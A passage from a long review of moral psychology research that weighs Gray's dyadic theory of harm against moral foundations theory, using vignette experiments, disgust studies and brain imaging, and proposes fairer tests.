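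Agreement between liberals and conservatives would also leave open whether morality is one thing or many. If both groups answered every question identically, they might share one value or five. Haidt and Joseph proposed moral foundations theory to explain differences between cultures, and it could still be true if all American voters had the same moral profile.

Studies of political differences in morality would be more useful if they compared liberals and conservatives who agree about who is harmed. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both believe that burning a flag in private harms nobody, including the nation, God and the person who burns it. If the conservative still condemns it and the liberal does not, something besides perceived harm must explain their disagreement. If liberals and conservatives who agree about the harm almost always agree about the act too, monists can reasonably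 say that the well-known political differences come from different views of who is harmed.

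## Experiments on judgment: whether every wrong is seen as a harm

Kurt Gray predicts that people who condemn an act almost always think it hurts someone, which psychologists can test by asking them. His theory of dyadic morality is probably the most developed form of monism about moral psychology. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which one mind intentionally makes another suffer. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, revised the theory and conceded that its early claims went beyond the evidence. According to Deseret News (2025), Gray's book *Outraged* still places the perception of harm at the core of all moral judgment. Gray is describing how people judge, unlike Sam Harris, who also argues that morality ought to be about harm.

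### From a broken norm to a victim

When people read that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl and she cried, they think he did something wrong, even though "gish" is not a word. Schein and Gray use this example to argue that people respond to the structure of dyadic harm, even when they don't know what the act was. They use "harm" only in this dyadic sense, so an earthquake that kills thousands doesn't count as harm, because nobody intended it. In the experiments in *Promiscuous condemnation*, participants often judged nonsense acts such as "John pelled" to be immoral, especially when the story mentioned intention and suffering.

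On this theory, an act seems immoral when it breaks a norm, produces a negative feeling, and appears to harm someone. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm but upsets nobody. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. They may call this wrong, but people also call a misspelling wrong, and few would say he deserves punishment. If he spits in someone else's soup, he has a victim, and most people would condemn him morally.

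Schein and Gray insist that harm is whatever the person judging perceives as harmful. Some Brahmans in India think it is very wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. An outsider sees no victim, but these Brahmans believe that the son's vegetarian diet purifies his father's soul and that eating chicken condemns it to suffer. Womick and colleagues' research on assumptions of vulnerability applies the same idea to American politics.

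Harm is also a matter of degree. It seems greatest when it is clear that the agent acts on purpose, that the victim can suffer and that the agent causes the suffering. A company director who slaps a two-year-old meets all these conditions, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant meets hardly any. In one of Schein and Gray's experiments, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for lying and prostitution, and 850 for gossip and disrespect. Their judgments of immorality followed a similar gradient.

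The last part of the theory is a feedback loop. Seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, and thinking an act wrong makes people see harm in it. Schein and Gray call the second process "dyadic completion", because people fill in whichever part of the template is missing. Attitudes to masturbation illustrate the loop. In the early 1700s an anonymous pamphlet, *Onania*, set off a moral panic by describing the terrible harms masturbation supposedly caused. By 1890 a health guide by Dr Kellogg was quoting the claim that it had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. In *Moralization and harmification*, Schein and Gray use the same loop to explain why people now apply words such as "bullying" and "trauma" to more and more things.

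Schein and Gray call their view a form of pluralism because they accept that cultures moralize many different values. But in this report's terms they are monists about psychology, because they think the moral foundations, like genres of music, are useful labels rather than separate mechanisms in the mind.

### What would count against the theory

If a soul, a nation and a flag can all be victims, researchers can find a victim for any act that anyone condemns. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) raised this worry early, arguing that the theory that every wrong is seen as a harm seemed to build harm into the meaning of morality. Haidt, Graham and Ditto later made a similar complaint on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They suggested that if impurity is just harm to the soul and disrespect is just harm to authority, the theory has only relabeled various moral concerns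 as "harm".

Schein and Gray make predictions that could fail. The more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it should seem, whatever kind of act it is. They allow exceptions, but expect them to be rare, unstable and sustained only by effortful reasoning. They say that damage to an abstract value matters because it leads to suffering. One of Shweder's Indian participants, for example, explained that a widow who eats "hot" food loses her sanctity and then suffers for it. So if many people quickly and confidently condemned disloyalty while believing that nobody would suffer from it, that would count against the theory. In 2018, Schein and Gray wrote that researchers still needed to test whether conservatives intuitively see harm in disloyalty.

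Whether an experiment can refute the theory therefore depends heavily on how it measures harm. Asking who suffers from flag-burning, and how, is better than asking whether it is "harmful", because people may say yes just to express disapproval.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto distinguish the strong claim that all moral judgment comes down to harm from the weak claim that harm is the most common or most important moral concern. They say that Gray and his colleagues assert the strong claim but test the weak one. For instance, when Schein and Gray asked people for an example of something morally wrong, more than 90% named a harmful act such as murder or abuse. But the examples people think of first may not represent the whole category. Most people asked to name a fruit would probably say an apple or a banana, though lemons are also fruit. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept the weak claim, at least for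 Western cultures, and admit that they had sometimes given the impression that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life.

### Harmless stories and moral dumbfounding

To refute the strong claim, pluralists need acts that people condemn without seeing a victim. In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published a study that convinced many psychologists that such acts are common. They presented stories to 360 adults and children of higher and lower social class in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one, a family eats its dog after the dog dies in an accident. In others, a brother and sister kiss passionately, a woman cleans her bathroom with an old flag, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it for dinner. Most of the better-off Philadelphians were permissive, while most of the poorer participants in Recife, the less westernized of the two Brazilian cities,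 condemned the acts. Among the groups that treated the acts as moral wrongs, how much an act bothered people predicted their judgments better than whether they thought it harmful.

*Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited* (2019) argues that the researchers never established that participants saw no harm. They treated harm as something one individual does to another, so they did not test whether participants believed the acts injured God or the community. This is a serious gap in a study of cultures whose members may well believe such things. The article also suggests that offence could itself be a harm, since on average 73% of participants said it would bother them to see someone perform the disgusting acts. But that would make the strong claim true by definition, because everyone who disapproved of an act would be its victim.

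Schein and Gray point to another result from the 1993 study. In the story about the siblings, 59% of adults named someone who was harmed, and 64% thought the pair deserved punishment. The two figures are close, but they are totals for the whole group, so they don't show that the people who saw a victim were the same ones who wanted punishment.

The best-known story is about the siblings Julie and Mark. In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy used it in interviews where the experimenter argued against the reasons participants gave. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, a response the researchers named moral dumbfounding. They never formally published the study, but it became one of the most discussed findings in moral psychology because it seemed to show that people condemn some acts even when all harm has been removed.

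In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman checked whether participants accepted the story. Among other things, they asked how believable it was that sex between the siblings would have no bad consequences. Participants tended not to believe it, and they went on doubting it in interviews even after the researchers argued that the act was harmless. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, found that people condemned supposedly harmless taboo acts more when they thought the acts more likely to cause harm. This helps explain the interviews, because taking a risk can be wrong even when no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still risked other people's lives. Julie and Mark likewise risked their relationship and their family, even though they were lucky in the story.

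The interviews therefore don't prove that people condemn acts they believe to be harmless. But perceived harm may not have produced the verdict. Someone may refuse to believe that incest could end well because they find it repellent. Schein and Gray compare the participants to people afraid of flying, who could not explain their fear if an interviewer banned them from mentioning danger. The comparison works only if perceived harm causes the condemnation, which is the point in dispute.

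The anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch offer a different explanation for why people are lost for words, based on research in Madagascar. According to Cognition and Culture's *Astuti and Bloch on "Incest, intentionality, and morality"*, people there who think about incest consider who is to blame, but they are more troubled by what society would be like if incest, an attack on kinship itself, were allowed. On this account people are reacting to something, which a monist could call an enormous harm and a pluralist could call a threat to the social order, a concern that belongs more naturally with loyalty or authority.

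Schein and Gray also object to the stories themselves, comparing a theory of morality built on sex with frozen chickens to a theory of mammals built on the platypus. They are right that such cases reveal little about everyday moral life, but odd cases are useful for testing claims about *all* moral judgment, just as the egg-laying platypus refutes the claim that all mammals bear live young.

### Victims that people see at a glance

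Haidt argues that people use reasoning to defend their intuitions. This suggests that people who mention a victim first feel that an act is wrong and then look for someone it might have hurt. If this search takes deliberate effort, people in a hurry should find fewer victims.

Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested in 2014 whether people see harm in every wrong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were and whether they had victims. The acts were either clearly harmful, like murder, clearly harmless, like taking the bus, or offensive but apparently victimless, like rubbing excrement on a Bible. Half the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly with their gut reaction. Those in a hurry saw more harm, which suggests that people don't rely only on slow reasoning to identify victims, and may even need time to decide that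 an offensive act hurts nobody.

This is a problem for the idea that talk of harm is just an afterthought, but less of one for pluralism, because Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that people automatically fill in victims. A person might feel disgust at the Bible story, judge it wrong because of the disgust and imagine a victim, all within a second. The speed of the responses shows that people imagine victims easily, but it doesn't show that they do so before they judge.

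The feedback loop creates a problem for Gray's side. The theory predicts that harm and immorality will go together because each causes the other. A strong correlation should therefore appear whether harm causes condemnation, condemnation causes perceptions of harm, or both. Only the first would support monism, and ratings collected at one moment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Another experiment by Schein and Gray used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. They used the words "incest", "bestiality" and "prostitution" to represent violations of purity. The more strongly participants linked these words with immorality, the more they linked them with harm rather than disloyalty. But disloyalty was a weak comparison, since hardly anyone thinks bestiality is mainly a betrayal of the group. Comparing harm with degradation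 would have been a harder test. Including "prostitution" also made a link with harm more likely, because many people see prostitutes as victims.

Haidt, Graham and Ditto add that the seven studies in this series, published in 2015, were too small to support the claim that liberals and conservatives judge alike. The samples ranged from 79 to 111 people, and the researchers counted moderates as conservatives. With about 50 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than half a standard deviation, so the studies could easily have missed modest political differences.

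### Weird acts and serious acts

Experiments that compare harm with purity usually use violence or cruelty as examples of harm, and acts like sex with a dead chicken as examples of impurity. In 2015 Gray and Jonathan Keeney pointed out that the purity scenarios were also weirder and less serious. If people judge murder and sex with a chicken differently, they may be responding to how grave or strange the acts are, in which case the difference isn't evidence that the mind has a separate system for purity. Gray and Keeney also found that the more harmful people thought purity violations such as selling one's soul were, the more strongly they condemned them. The correlation of 0.70 is strong, but it means perceived harm accounted for only about half the variation in condemnation (0.70² = 0.49).

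Jesse Graham replied in a comment called *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*. In a reply he wrote with Haidt and Ditto, the three argue that such studies test a version of their theory that they don't hold. They think an act can set off more than one concern, as when a man masturbates to a picture of his sister and people find this both degrading and hurtful to her. It would be surprising for a purity violation to seem harmful as well if purity were a module in Fodor's strict sense, but their view of modules is looser.

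Gray and Keeney called their rejoinder *Disconfirming Moral Foundations Theory on Its Own Terms*. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Schein and Gray justify this claim by saying that their studies used scenarios, definitions and theory that moral foundations researchers had developed. This is a fair way to show that past experiments were flawed, but if the standard scenarios are as bad a sample of impurity as Gray and Keeney say, results from them cannot refute a purity foundation any better than they can support one.

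*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, by Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, makes a broader version of the criticism. It identifies at least nine common understandings of purity in the research, from disrespecting God to touching faeces. A single mechanism would probably not deal with all nine. Still, psychologists' inconsistent use of a word is poor evidence about ordinary people's minds, and Schein and Gray's own definition of harm also covers very different acts, such as a stabbing and the spiritual defilement of a dead father.

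The weirdness of purity scenarios also may not explain the results obtained with them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare weird harms with ordinary impurities. The best experimental result to test this way is the one pluralists have relied on most.

### Accidents, intentions and incest

Putting peanuts in a salad without knowing about a guest's allergy is far less wrong than doing it to harm the guest. In *When ignorance is no excuse*, Young and Saxe (2011) found that intention matters less for acts such as incest and eating taboo substances. Participants judged accidental purity violations, such as sleeping with someone without knowing that they are a sibling, more harshly than accidental harms, but they judged failed attempts to harm someone more harshly than failed attempts to do something impure. Neither difference was explained by how much participants thought the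 person knew, intended or controlled. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications, Gilad Feldman and his students successfully repeated most of the experiments in 2021.

If people used the same template for every wrong, intention should affect their judgments of every wrong equally. Schein and Gray answer that murder is more serious than incest, and that intention, as one element of harm, should make a bigger difference where there is more harm. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show what this reply can and cannot explain.

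| | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 9 | 3 |
| Incest, if an accident always removes two thirds of the wrongness | 6 | 2 |
| Incest, with the kind of pattern that Young and Saxe found | 6 | 4 |

In the second row, intention makes a difference of four points for incest and six for assault only because assault is worse. This difference in severity could not make accidental incest worse than accidental assault, as in the third row. If incest is the less serious act, it should still be less serious when both are accidents. This result is even harder to fit into the theory's definition of harm. Two people who don't know they are siblings are not intentional agents of anything, so the act matches the template poorly and should hardly seem immoral.

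A 2016 imaging study by Alek Chakroff, Young, Saxe and their colleagues supported Young and Saxe's conclusion. They scanned people reading about harmful and impure acts and looked at the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is active when people think about what others believe or intend. It responded more to the harmful acts. The fine pattern of its activity also differed between intentional and accidental harms, but the researchers found no such difference for impure acts. The more clearly the pattern distinguished the two kinds of harm, the more intention influenced people's moral judgments. The failure to find a difference for impure acts is the weakest part of this evidence, because a scanner can miss a pattern that exists. The choice of scenarios may also matter, if a story about incest gives readers less reason to wonder what someone was thinking than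 a story about poisoning does.

Tom Kupfer, Yoel Inbar and Joshua Tybur reported a more direct challenge in 2020. They replaced the usual purity scenarios with more ordinary ones, such as defecating in public, and compared them with harms such as theft. Intention now had a large and roughly equal effect on judgments of both. In a second study, where all the acts were disgusting, intention mattered more for everyday acts that affected others, like serving contaminated food, than for bizarre acts that people did to themselves, like drinking urine. So the original difference may depend on the strangeness of the acts, or on the absence of another person, and have little to do with purity itself.

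Intention can also matter more for some wrongs than for others without those wrongs belonging to separate moral systems. Carly Giffin and Tania Lombrozo found in 2016 that ignorance excuses people less when they break rules of strict liability, such as speed limits, which apply regardless of what the driver knew. That is no reason to think the mind has a separate moral foundation for traffic. Astuti and Bloch's research suggests something similar about incest. The people they describe distinguish couples who acted knowingly from those who did not, but think the damage needs repairing in both cases.

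Young and Saxe's result is therefore reliable for the cases they used but less general than it first seemed. Monists can explain why people judge ordinary impure acts the way they judge harms. To explain judgments of accidental incest, they still need to appeal to something besides severity, for example by saying that people assume the siblings should have known.

### Whether disgust makes judgments harsher

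If purity rests on disgust, then disgust from an irrelevant source, which psychologists call incidental disgust, might also affect moral judgment. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The participants judged moral violations more harshly when the description included the word. A few even found fault with a student who had simply chosen interesting topics for discussion. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported harsher judgments after exposing people to a bad smell, a filthy desk or a disgusting film, though in some of the experiments the effect appeared only among people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

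These famous results have not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control participant about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smells and tastes seemed to have a larger effect. The overall effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

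Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported in 2011 that a bitter drink made people judge moral violations more harshly than a sweet drink or water did. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 laboratories with 1,137 participants, and in 2020 they reported no reliable effect.

This result deprives pluralists of a striking piece of evidence, but moral foundations theory doesn't need it. The theory says that people condemn certain acts because those acts disgust them, and a disgusting smell in the room is unrelated to the act being judged. The result is also slightly awkward for Schein and Gray, who cited some of the same research to show that negative feeling strengthens moral judgment, though they acknowledged the doubts about it.

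People's feelings about the act itself are more relevant. Schein, Ritter and Gray's *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* reports three studies in which people who were more disgusted by an act also condemned it more. Among people who saw equal harm in the act, this link was weaker and in many cases disappeared. The researchers concluded that disgusting acts seem immoral to the extent that they seem harmful. But if condemning an act leads people to see more harm in it, as the feedback loop implies, the harm ratings partly measure condemnation. Adjusting for them would then weaken the link with disgust even if disgust had caused the condemnation.

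In a later study, *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) separated bodily arousal from people's opinion of how disgusting an act is. Participants took either a placebo or propranolol, a drug that dampens arousal, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The drug did not directly change how harshly participants judged. Perceived harm predicted condemnation for every type of scenario, and ratings of disgustingness were especially important for unusual purity scenarios. Gray and his colleagues present this as a reconciliation of the two sides that needs no moral foundations. However, it is a noticeable retreat from the idea that disgust matters only as far as it signals harm, and a pluralist could reasonably count the special role of disgust in those purity scenarios as support for pluralism.

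### Suicide and modified food

Suicide is an unusual case because the agent and the victim are the same person. Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Young gave American adults obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong participants thought the homicides were, but did not significantly predict this for the suicides, even when the researchers included harm to others and to God. People condemned suicide more if they thought it tainted the soul, felt more disgust at the obituary or scored higher on purity. This was also true of liberals and the non-religious.

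Gray replied in 2014 that harm concerns do predict judgments of suicide. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014), in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, answered that purity still matters more. This is one of the better results for pluralism, because they asked about several possible victims, including a supernatural one. A monist's remaining reply is that a tainted soul is a damaged soul, and some participants may well see it that way, since a soul can go to hell. But for those who don't believe that the dead suffer, taint would have to count as harm without any suffering, which would make the strong claim that every wrong is seen as a harm impossible to refute.

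A similar dispute arose over genetically modified food, with both sides analysing the same survey. Sydney Scott, Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed Americans and found that most opponents of such food said they would ban it whatever the risks and benefits. Scott and her colleagues called these people moral absolutists and linked their opposition to disgust. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, called this an empty absolutism, because people were only predicting that no benefit would change their minds. Gray and Schein found that the absolutists' judgments were slightly more sensitive to consequences than other people's. In their reanalysis, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral opposition as disgust did.

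Inbar and his co-authors (2016) replied that Gray and Schein had treated all opposition as moral. Someone who avoids modified food because it might be unhealthy may have no moral objection to it. When Inbar's team compared absolutists only with other opponents, disgust had 2.7 times the relative weight of perceived risk. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in disgust multiplied the odds that an opponent was an absolutist by about 1.7, and the same increase in perceived risk multiplied them by about 1.35.

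Both analyses can be right, because they concern different questions. Perceived harm seems to best explain why people oppose modified food, and disgust best explains why some opponents refuse to consider any trade-off. This is compatible with Schein and Gray's theory, in which emotions can strengthen a conviction once people have moralized something. It is harder to reconcile with the simpler claim that the amount of perceived harm determines how people judge.

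### A fairer test

Participants in the experiments on incest, flags and modified food bring long-held beliefs about these things, which an experimenter cannot remove by declaring an act harmless. Invented acts would avoid much of this problem. Researchers could extend the "John pelled" experiments by describing pelling as a custom in a fictional society and varying the facts. In one version, pelling causes a person pain. In another, pelling means treating something the society holds sacred as dirt, and the story gives no sign that anyone suffers. In a control version, it does neither. The versions should be equally strange, and pilot participants could help match the acts for seriousness.

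Researchers would also have to keep moral judgment from influencing the measure of perceived harm. One group of participants could say who suffers, if anyone, with gods, souls and the community among the possible answers. A second group could judge how wrong the act is. If the first group sees no more suffering in the sacred version than in the control version, dyadic morality predicts that the second group will not condemn the sacred version more. Moral foundations theory predicts that they will, at least if they come from cultures that stress purity.

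A further experiment could test whether perceived harm comes before condemnation or after it. Participants who condemn an act could learn that the victim they had in mind was never at risk. If their condemnation depends on perceived harm, they should become about as lenient towards desecration as towards an assault that turns out to have been a rehearsed scene in a play. If they accept the correction but still condemn the desecration, they must have had some other reason for condemning it.

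## Brain and body measurements: separate systems or shared ones

In experiments where people identify who suffers from an act, their condemnation of the act can change their answers. Brain scans and recordings from facial muscles depend less on what people say. Researchers have used both to test whether different moral concerns involve different biological systems.

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons by a few seconds. The scanner measures many thousands of small blocks of brain, called voxels, which are usually about three millimetres wide. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two mental processes can use different neurons and still activate the same voxel. A shared location is therefore only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

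### Average activity and patterns of activity

The older way to read a scan is to compare how active a region is during two kinds of task. If a region is more active on average when people read about cruelty than when they read about betrayal, it probably contributes more to one than to the other. But an average can hide a lot. Here are some invented readings from a region with only four voxels:

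| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story about cruelty | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Story about betrayal | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The region is equally active for both stories, yet the patterns are nearly opposite. A classifier is a program that learns to recognize such patterns from labelled examples. It might learn to add the readings from voxels 1 and 3 and subtract those from voxels 2 and 4, which gives 10 for cruelty and −10 for betrayal. If a new scan reads 6, 4, 7 and 3, the result is 6, so the classifier labels the scan as cruelty. Researchers test a classifier on scans it did not learn from and compare its accuracy with that of guessing.

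In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, the researcher Frederic Hopp gives an example from vision. Pictures of houses and pictures of faces both activate the ventral temporal cortex, but the pattern of activity there reveals which one a person is looking at.

A successful classifier shows that two sets of scans differ consistently, but not what the difference is. A classifier could probably learn to tell from scans whether a story was set in a kitchen or on a football pitch, but that wouldn't show that the brain has a special system for kitchens. So how researchers write their stories matters as much as how they analyse the scans.

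### Harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust

In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues scanned the brains of 38 adults as they read short stories about physical harm, dishonesty, sexually disgusting acts or morally neutral events. After each story, participants pressed a button to say whether the main character's actions were wrong. The researchers then compared average brain activity during the stories each person had called wrong with activity during the neutral stories.

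The three kinds of wrong activated largely different networks. Harmful acts activated regions that people use to understand and imagine physical actions. Dishonest acts activated regions involved in working out what others believe, and disgusting acts activated regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala. Only one small area, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, responded to all three. It also responded to harmful and dishonest stories that participants considered not wrong, so it is unlikely to be a centre for moral condemnation.

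Much of this difference may come from understanding the stories, which would weaken the support it seems to give pluralism. To follow a story about a punch, readers have to picture a movement, and to follow a story about a lie, they have to track who believes what. A story about a surprise party would probably activate many of the same regions as a story about fraud, since in both someone hides something from another person. When Parkinson and colleagues compared acts people judged wrong with acts of the same kind they judged not wrong, they found no significant differences. They had too little data to detect subtle ones, but they accept that the differences between networks seem to come mainly from the content of the stories and not from how wrong the acts seemed.

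The way the researchers chose the stories may be more informative about monism than the scans. They tested stories on 75 other people and kept a disgusting story only if at least 30% called the act wrong and at most 20% called it harmful, so for each of these stories at least 10% must have called the act wrong but not harmful. This is a problem for the claim that every wrong is seen as a harm. However, the researchers told people to judge harm without considering what would happen if others found out or if such acts became common, so some who called an act wrong but not harmful may have had one of those excluded harms in mind.

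### Moral values and the size of brain regions

In *Moral values are associated with individual differences in regional brain volume*, Lewis, Kanai and colleagues (2012) looked at the brain's structure instead of its activity. They gave the MFQ to 70 young adults in London and measured the amount of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, in different parts of each person's brain.

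People who scored higher on care and fairness combined tended to have more grey matter in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (a correlation of 0.47). Those who scored higher on the binding foundations tended to have more in the subcallosal gyrus, a region deep in the front of the brain (0.57). Among the binding foundations, authority (0.49) and purity (0.55) each correlated with that region's volume. Purity also correlated with the volume of part of the left insula, which is active when people feel disgust. Loyalty did not correlate significantly with the volume of any region.

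Taken at face value, these results suggest that the individualizing and binding foundations differ biologically, but that authority and purity hardly do. The correlations are probably too high, though, because with 70 people, the first statistical threshold excluded any correlation weaker than about 0.37. A region with a true correlation of 0.2 could have appeared in the results only if chance had made the correlation look nearly twice as strong.

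In *Modular morals*, Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues (2024) studied 607 participants, enough to detect correlations much weaker than those Lewis and his colleagues reported. They found no association between moral values and grey matter after correcting for the number of places in the brain they had searched. The study was not an exact replication because it used Curry's questionnaire about seven kinds of cooperation. But that questionnaire covers loyalty, deference and fairness, so one might expect at least some of the earlier associations to reappear. Similarly, in *The relationship between individual differences in gray matter volume and religiosity*, van Elk and Snoek (2019) fixed their hypotheses in advance, studied 211 people, and found no evidence for the smaller orbitofrontal cortex they had expected in religious people.

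Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms behind morality either have no particular location in the brain or do not affect grey matter volume. They also combined earlier neuroimaging studies of the seven kinds of cooperation and found evidence of both specialized and general mechanisms. The lack of correlations with volume therefore does not support monism. It is mostly a reason to give the 2012 findings little weight.

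### How the brain groups violations

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, asked which moral violations produce similar patterns of brain activity. Within a small sphere of brain, they correlated the pattern for each story with the pattern for every other story, then repeated this across the whole cortex. In the invented example above, the patterns for cruelty and betrayal correlate at −0.92 even though their averages are the same. Two stories may also both make a region very active while producing quite different patterns.

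The researchers scanned 39 adults, 14 of whom had a diagnosis of autism, and found no difference between the two groups in the resulting maps. Participants read 24 stories about harm (12 physical, 12 psychological), 24 about purity (12 about incest, 12 about contamination, such as drinking human blood) and 12 neutral stories. Chakroff's 2016 study of intention used some of the same scans.

Harm and purity stories produced similar patterns of brain activity in a network much like the one people use to think about other minds. But activity during harm stories was most alike in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain where the two halves meet, while activity during purity stories was alike across a wider set of regions, including the left inferior frontal gyrus. Both types of harm story showed this similarity in the precuneus, but incest and contamination stories each showed it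 in a different set of regions.

The results were similar when other people rated features of each act, such as how disgusting or weird it was, and a computer grouped the 48 moral stories by those ratings. When it sorted the stories into two groups, it separated harm from purity with only one mistake. When it sorted them into three, it split purity into incest and contamination and kept most of the harms together.

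These measurements provide some evidence that harm and purity differ, and about equally good evidence that purity is two things. A pluralist can reply that each foundation is a set of related modules, and that the modules in purity are only loosely related. That is possible, but we would still need a way to decide how to group the modules, which the scans were supposed to help with.

The stories also differed in ways that have nothing to do with moral foundations. On a wrongness scale from 1 to 4, participants gave intentional physical harms an average of 3.67, but intentional contamination only 2.39. The purity stories were also weirder, a complaint Gray and Keeney had made about earlier research. And raters thought incest (5.47) and contamination (5.71) were worse for the person who committed them than physical harms (4.22) or psychological ones (3.99). A monist could say that the purity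 violations do have victims, the people who commit them. The difference between the patterns for harm and purity might then reflect whether an act hurts someone else or oneself.

### Scans designed around the foundations

Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, covered all five original foundations and liberty. They used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions that earlier researchers had tested to make sure each brings a single foundation to mind. Some vignettes describe breaches of ordinary social norms, for comparison. The researchers divided care into physical and emotional harm, making eight categories of 15 vignettes each. They scanned 27 people, who had six seconds to read each vignette and rate how wrong the act was.

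The analysis looked for components, patterns of brain activity that varied with the category of the vignettes and were statistically independent of one another. The researchers described three possible outcomes, from most to least favourable to the idea that the brain has a module for each foundation:

1. a separate component for every foundation
2. one component for the individualizing foundations and one for the binding foundations
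3. components that separate some foundations from others in ways the theory does not predict

The results matched the third possibility. One component mainly distinguished loyalty and purity from social norms, with smaller contributions from physical harm, fairness and liberty. The other distinguished physical harm from loyalty, fairness and social norms. Participants had rated purity violations the most wrong of the moral categories, at about 3.1 out of 4, and loyalty violations the least wrong, at about 2.2. Because purity and loyalty both contributed strongly to the first component, that component cannot just reflect how wrong the acts seemed.

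A direct comparison of individualizing with binding foundations found no significant difference (p = 0.138). When the researchers left out authority, the difference became significant (p = 0.019). They suggest that people process authority differently from loyalty and purity. But they chose to leave out authority after seeing the first results from the same 27 people, so the idea needs testing on others. A sample this small could also have missed components that exist.

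Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, used the same type of vignettes with 64 people and analysed the scans in both ways described above. Average activity favoured a shared system, because moral violations of every type activated the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and other regions that people use to think about minds more than breaches of social norms did, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. But a classifier could reliably identify from the patterns of activity which foundation was violated in the vignette a person was judging. These patterns were spread across the cortex, not concentrated in one place for each foundation.

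Hopp takes the results to mean that monism and pluralism can be compatible. His colleague René Weber was surprised at how clearly the individualizing and binding foundations divided. Violations of the binding foundations produced more activity in regions that process other people's actions. Khoudary and colleagues had found no such division until they dropped the authority foundation, so the two studies agree only in part.

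The classifier's success rules out a form of monism that few monists hold, in which the brain responds in exactly the same way to every wrong. On Gray's theory, for instance, people could see very different kinds of harm in a beating and a betrayal. The topics of the vignettes may also have helped the classifier, since stories about disloyalty tend to involve teams, families or countries, and those about disobedience bosses, parents or teachers.

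Two other results suggest that a recognizable pattern is not enough to establish a foundation. According to UC Santa Barbara, the classifier could also recognize breaches of social norms, which are not a moral foundation. Khoudary's team cites a 2018 study by Lily Tsoi and colleagues in which the patterns for physical and emotional harm differed in two brain regions, so counting every distinguishable pattern as a foundation would mean splitting care into two.

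Hopp and colleagues also found that liberals and conservatives responded differently to violations of the foundations, as moral foundations theory predicts. However, Womick and colleagues' account of assumed vulnerability also predicts a difference, since people who disagree about who is vulnerable should react differently to the same story. A sample of 64 people may be enough to compare kinds of story that everyone reads, but it is small for comparing groups of people, as the research on grey matter shows.

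### A pattern that predicts how wrong an act seems

The classifier in the 2023 study identified the kind of wrong. Two years later, Hopp, Youk and colleagues looked for a pattern that would predict the *degree* of wrong, whatever its kind. Their preprint, *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, covers four groups with 151 people in total. A prediction of this sort is a weighted sum of the readings:

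predicted wrongness = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + constant

Here *x*₁ is the activity in the first voxel, *w*₁ is the weight the computer gives it, and so on through the brain. The researchers worked out the weights from the first group and applied them unchanged to the others. The table gives results from a version that leaves out the occipital lobe, which processes vision. The researchers ran this version to check that the predictions did not depend mainly on the brain's response to what people saw.

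| Group | People | Correlation of predicted with actual ratings | Average correlation within one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Validation | 30 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Replication | 27 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Generalization | 30 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

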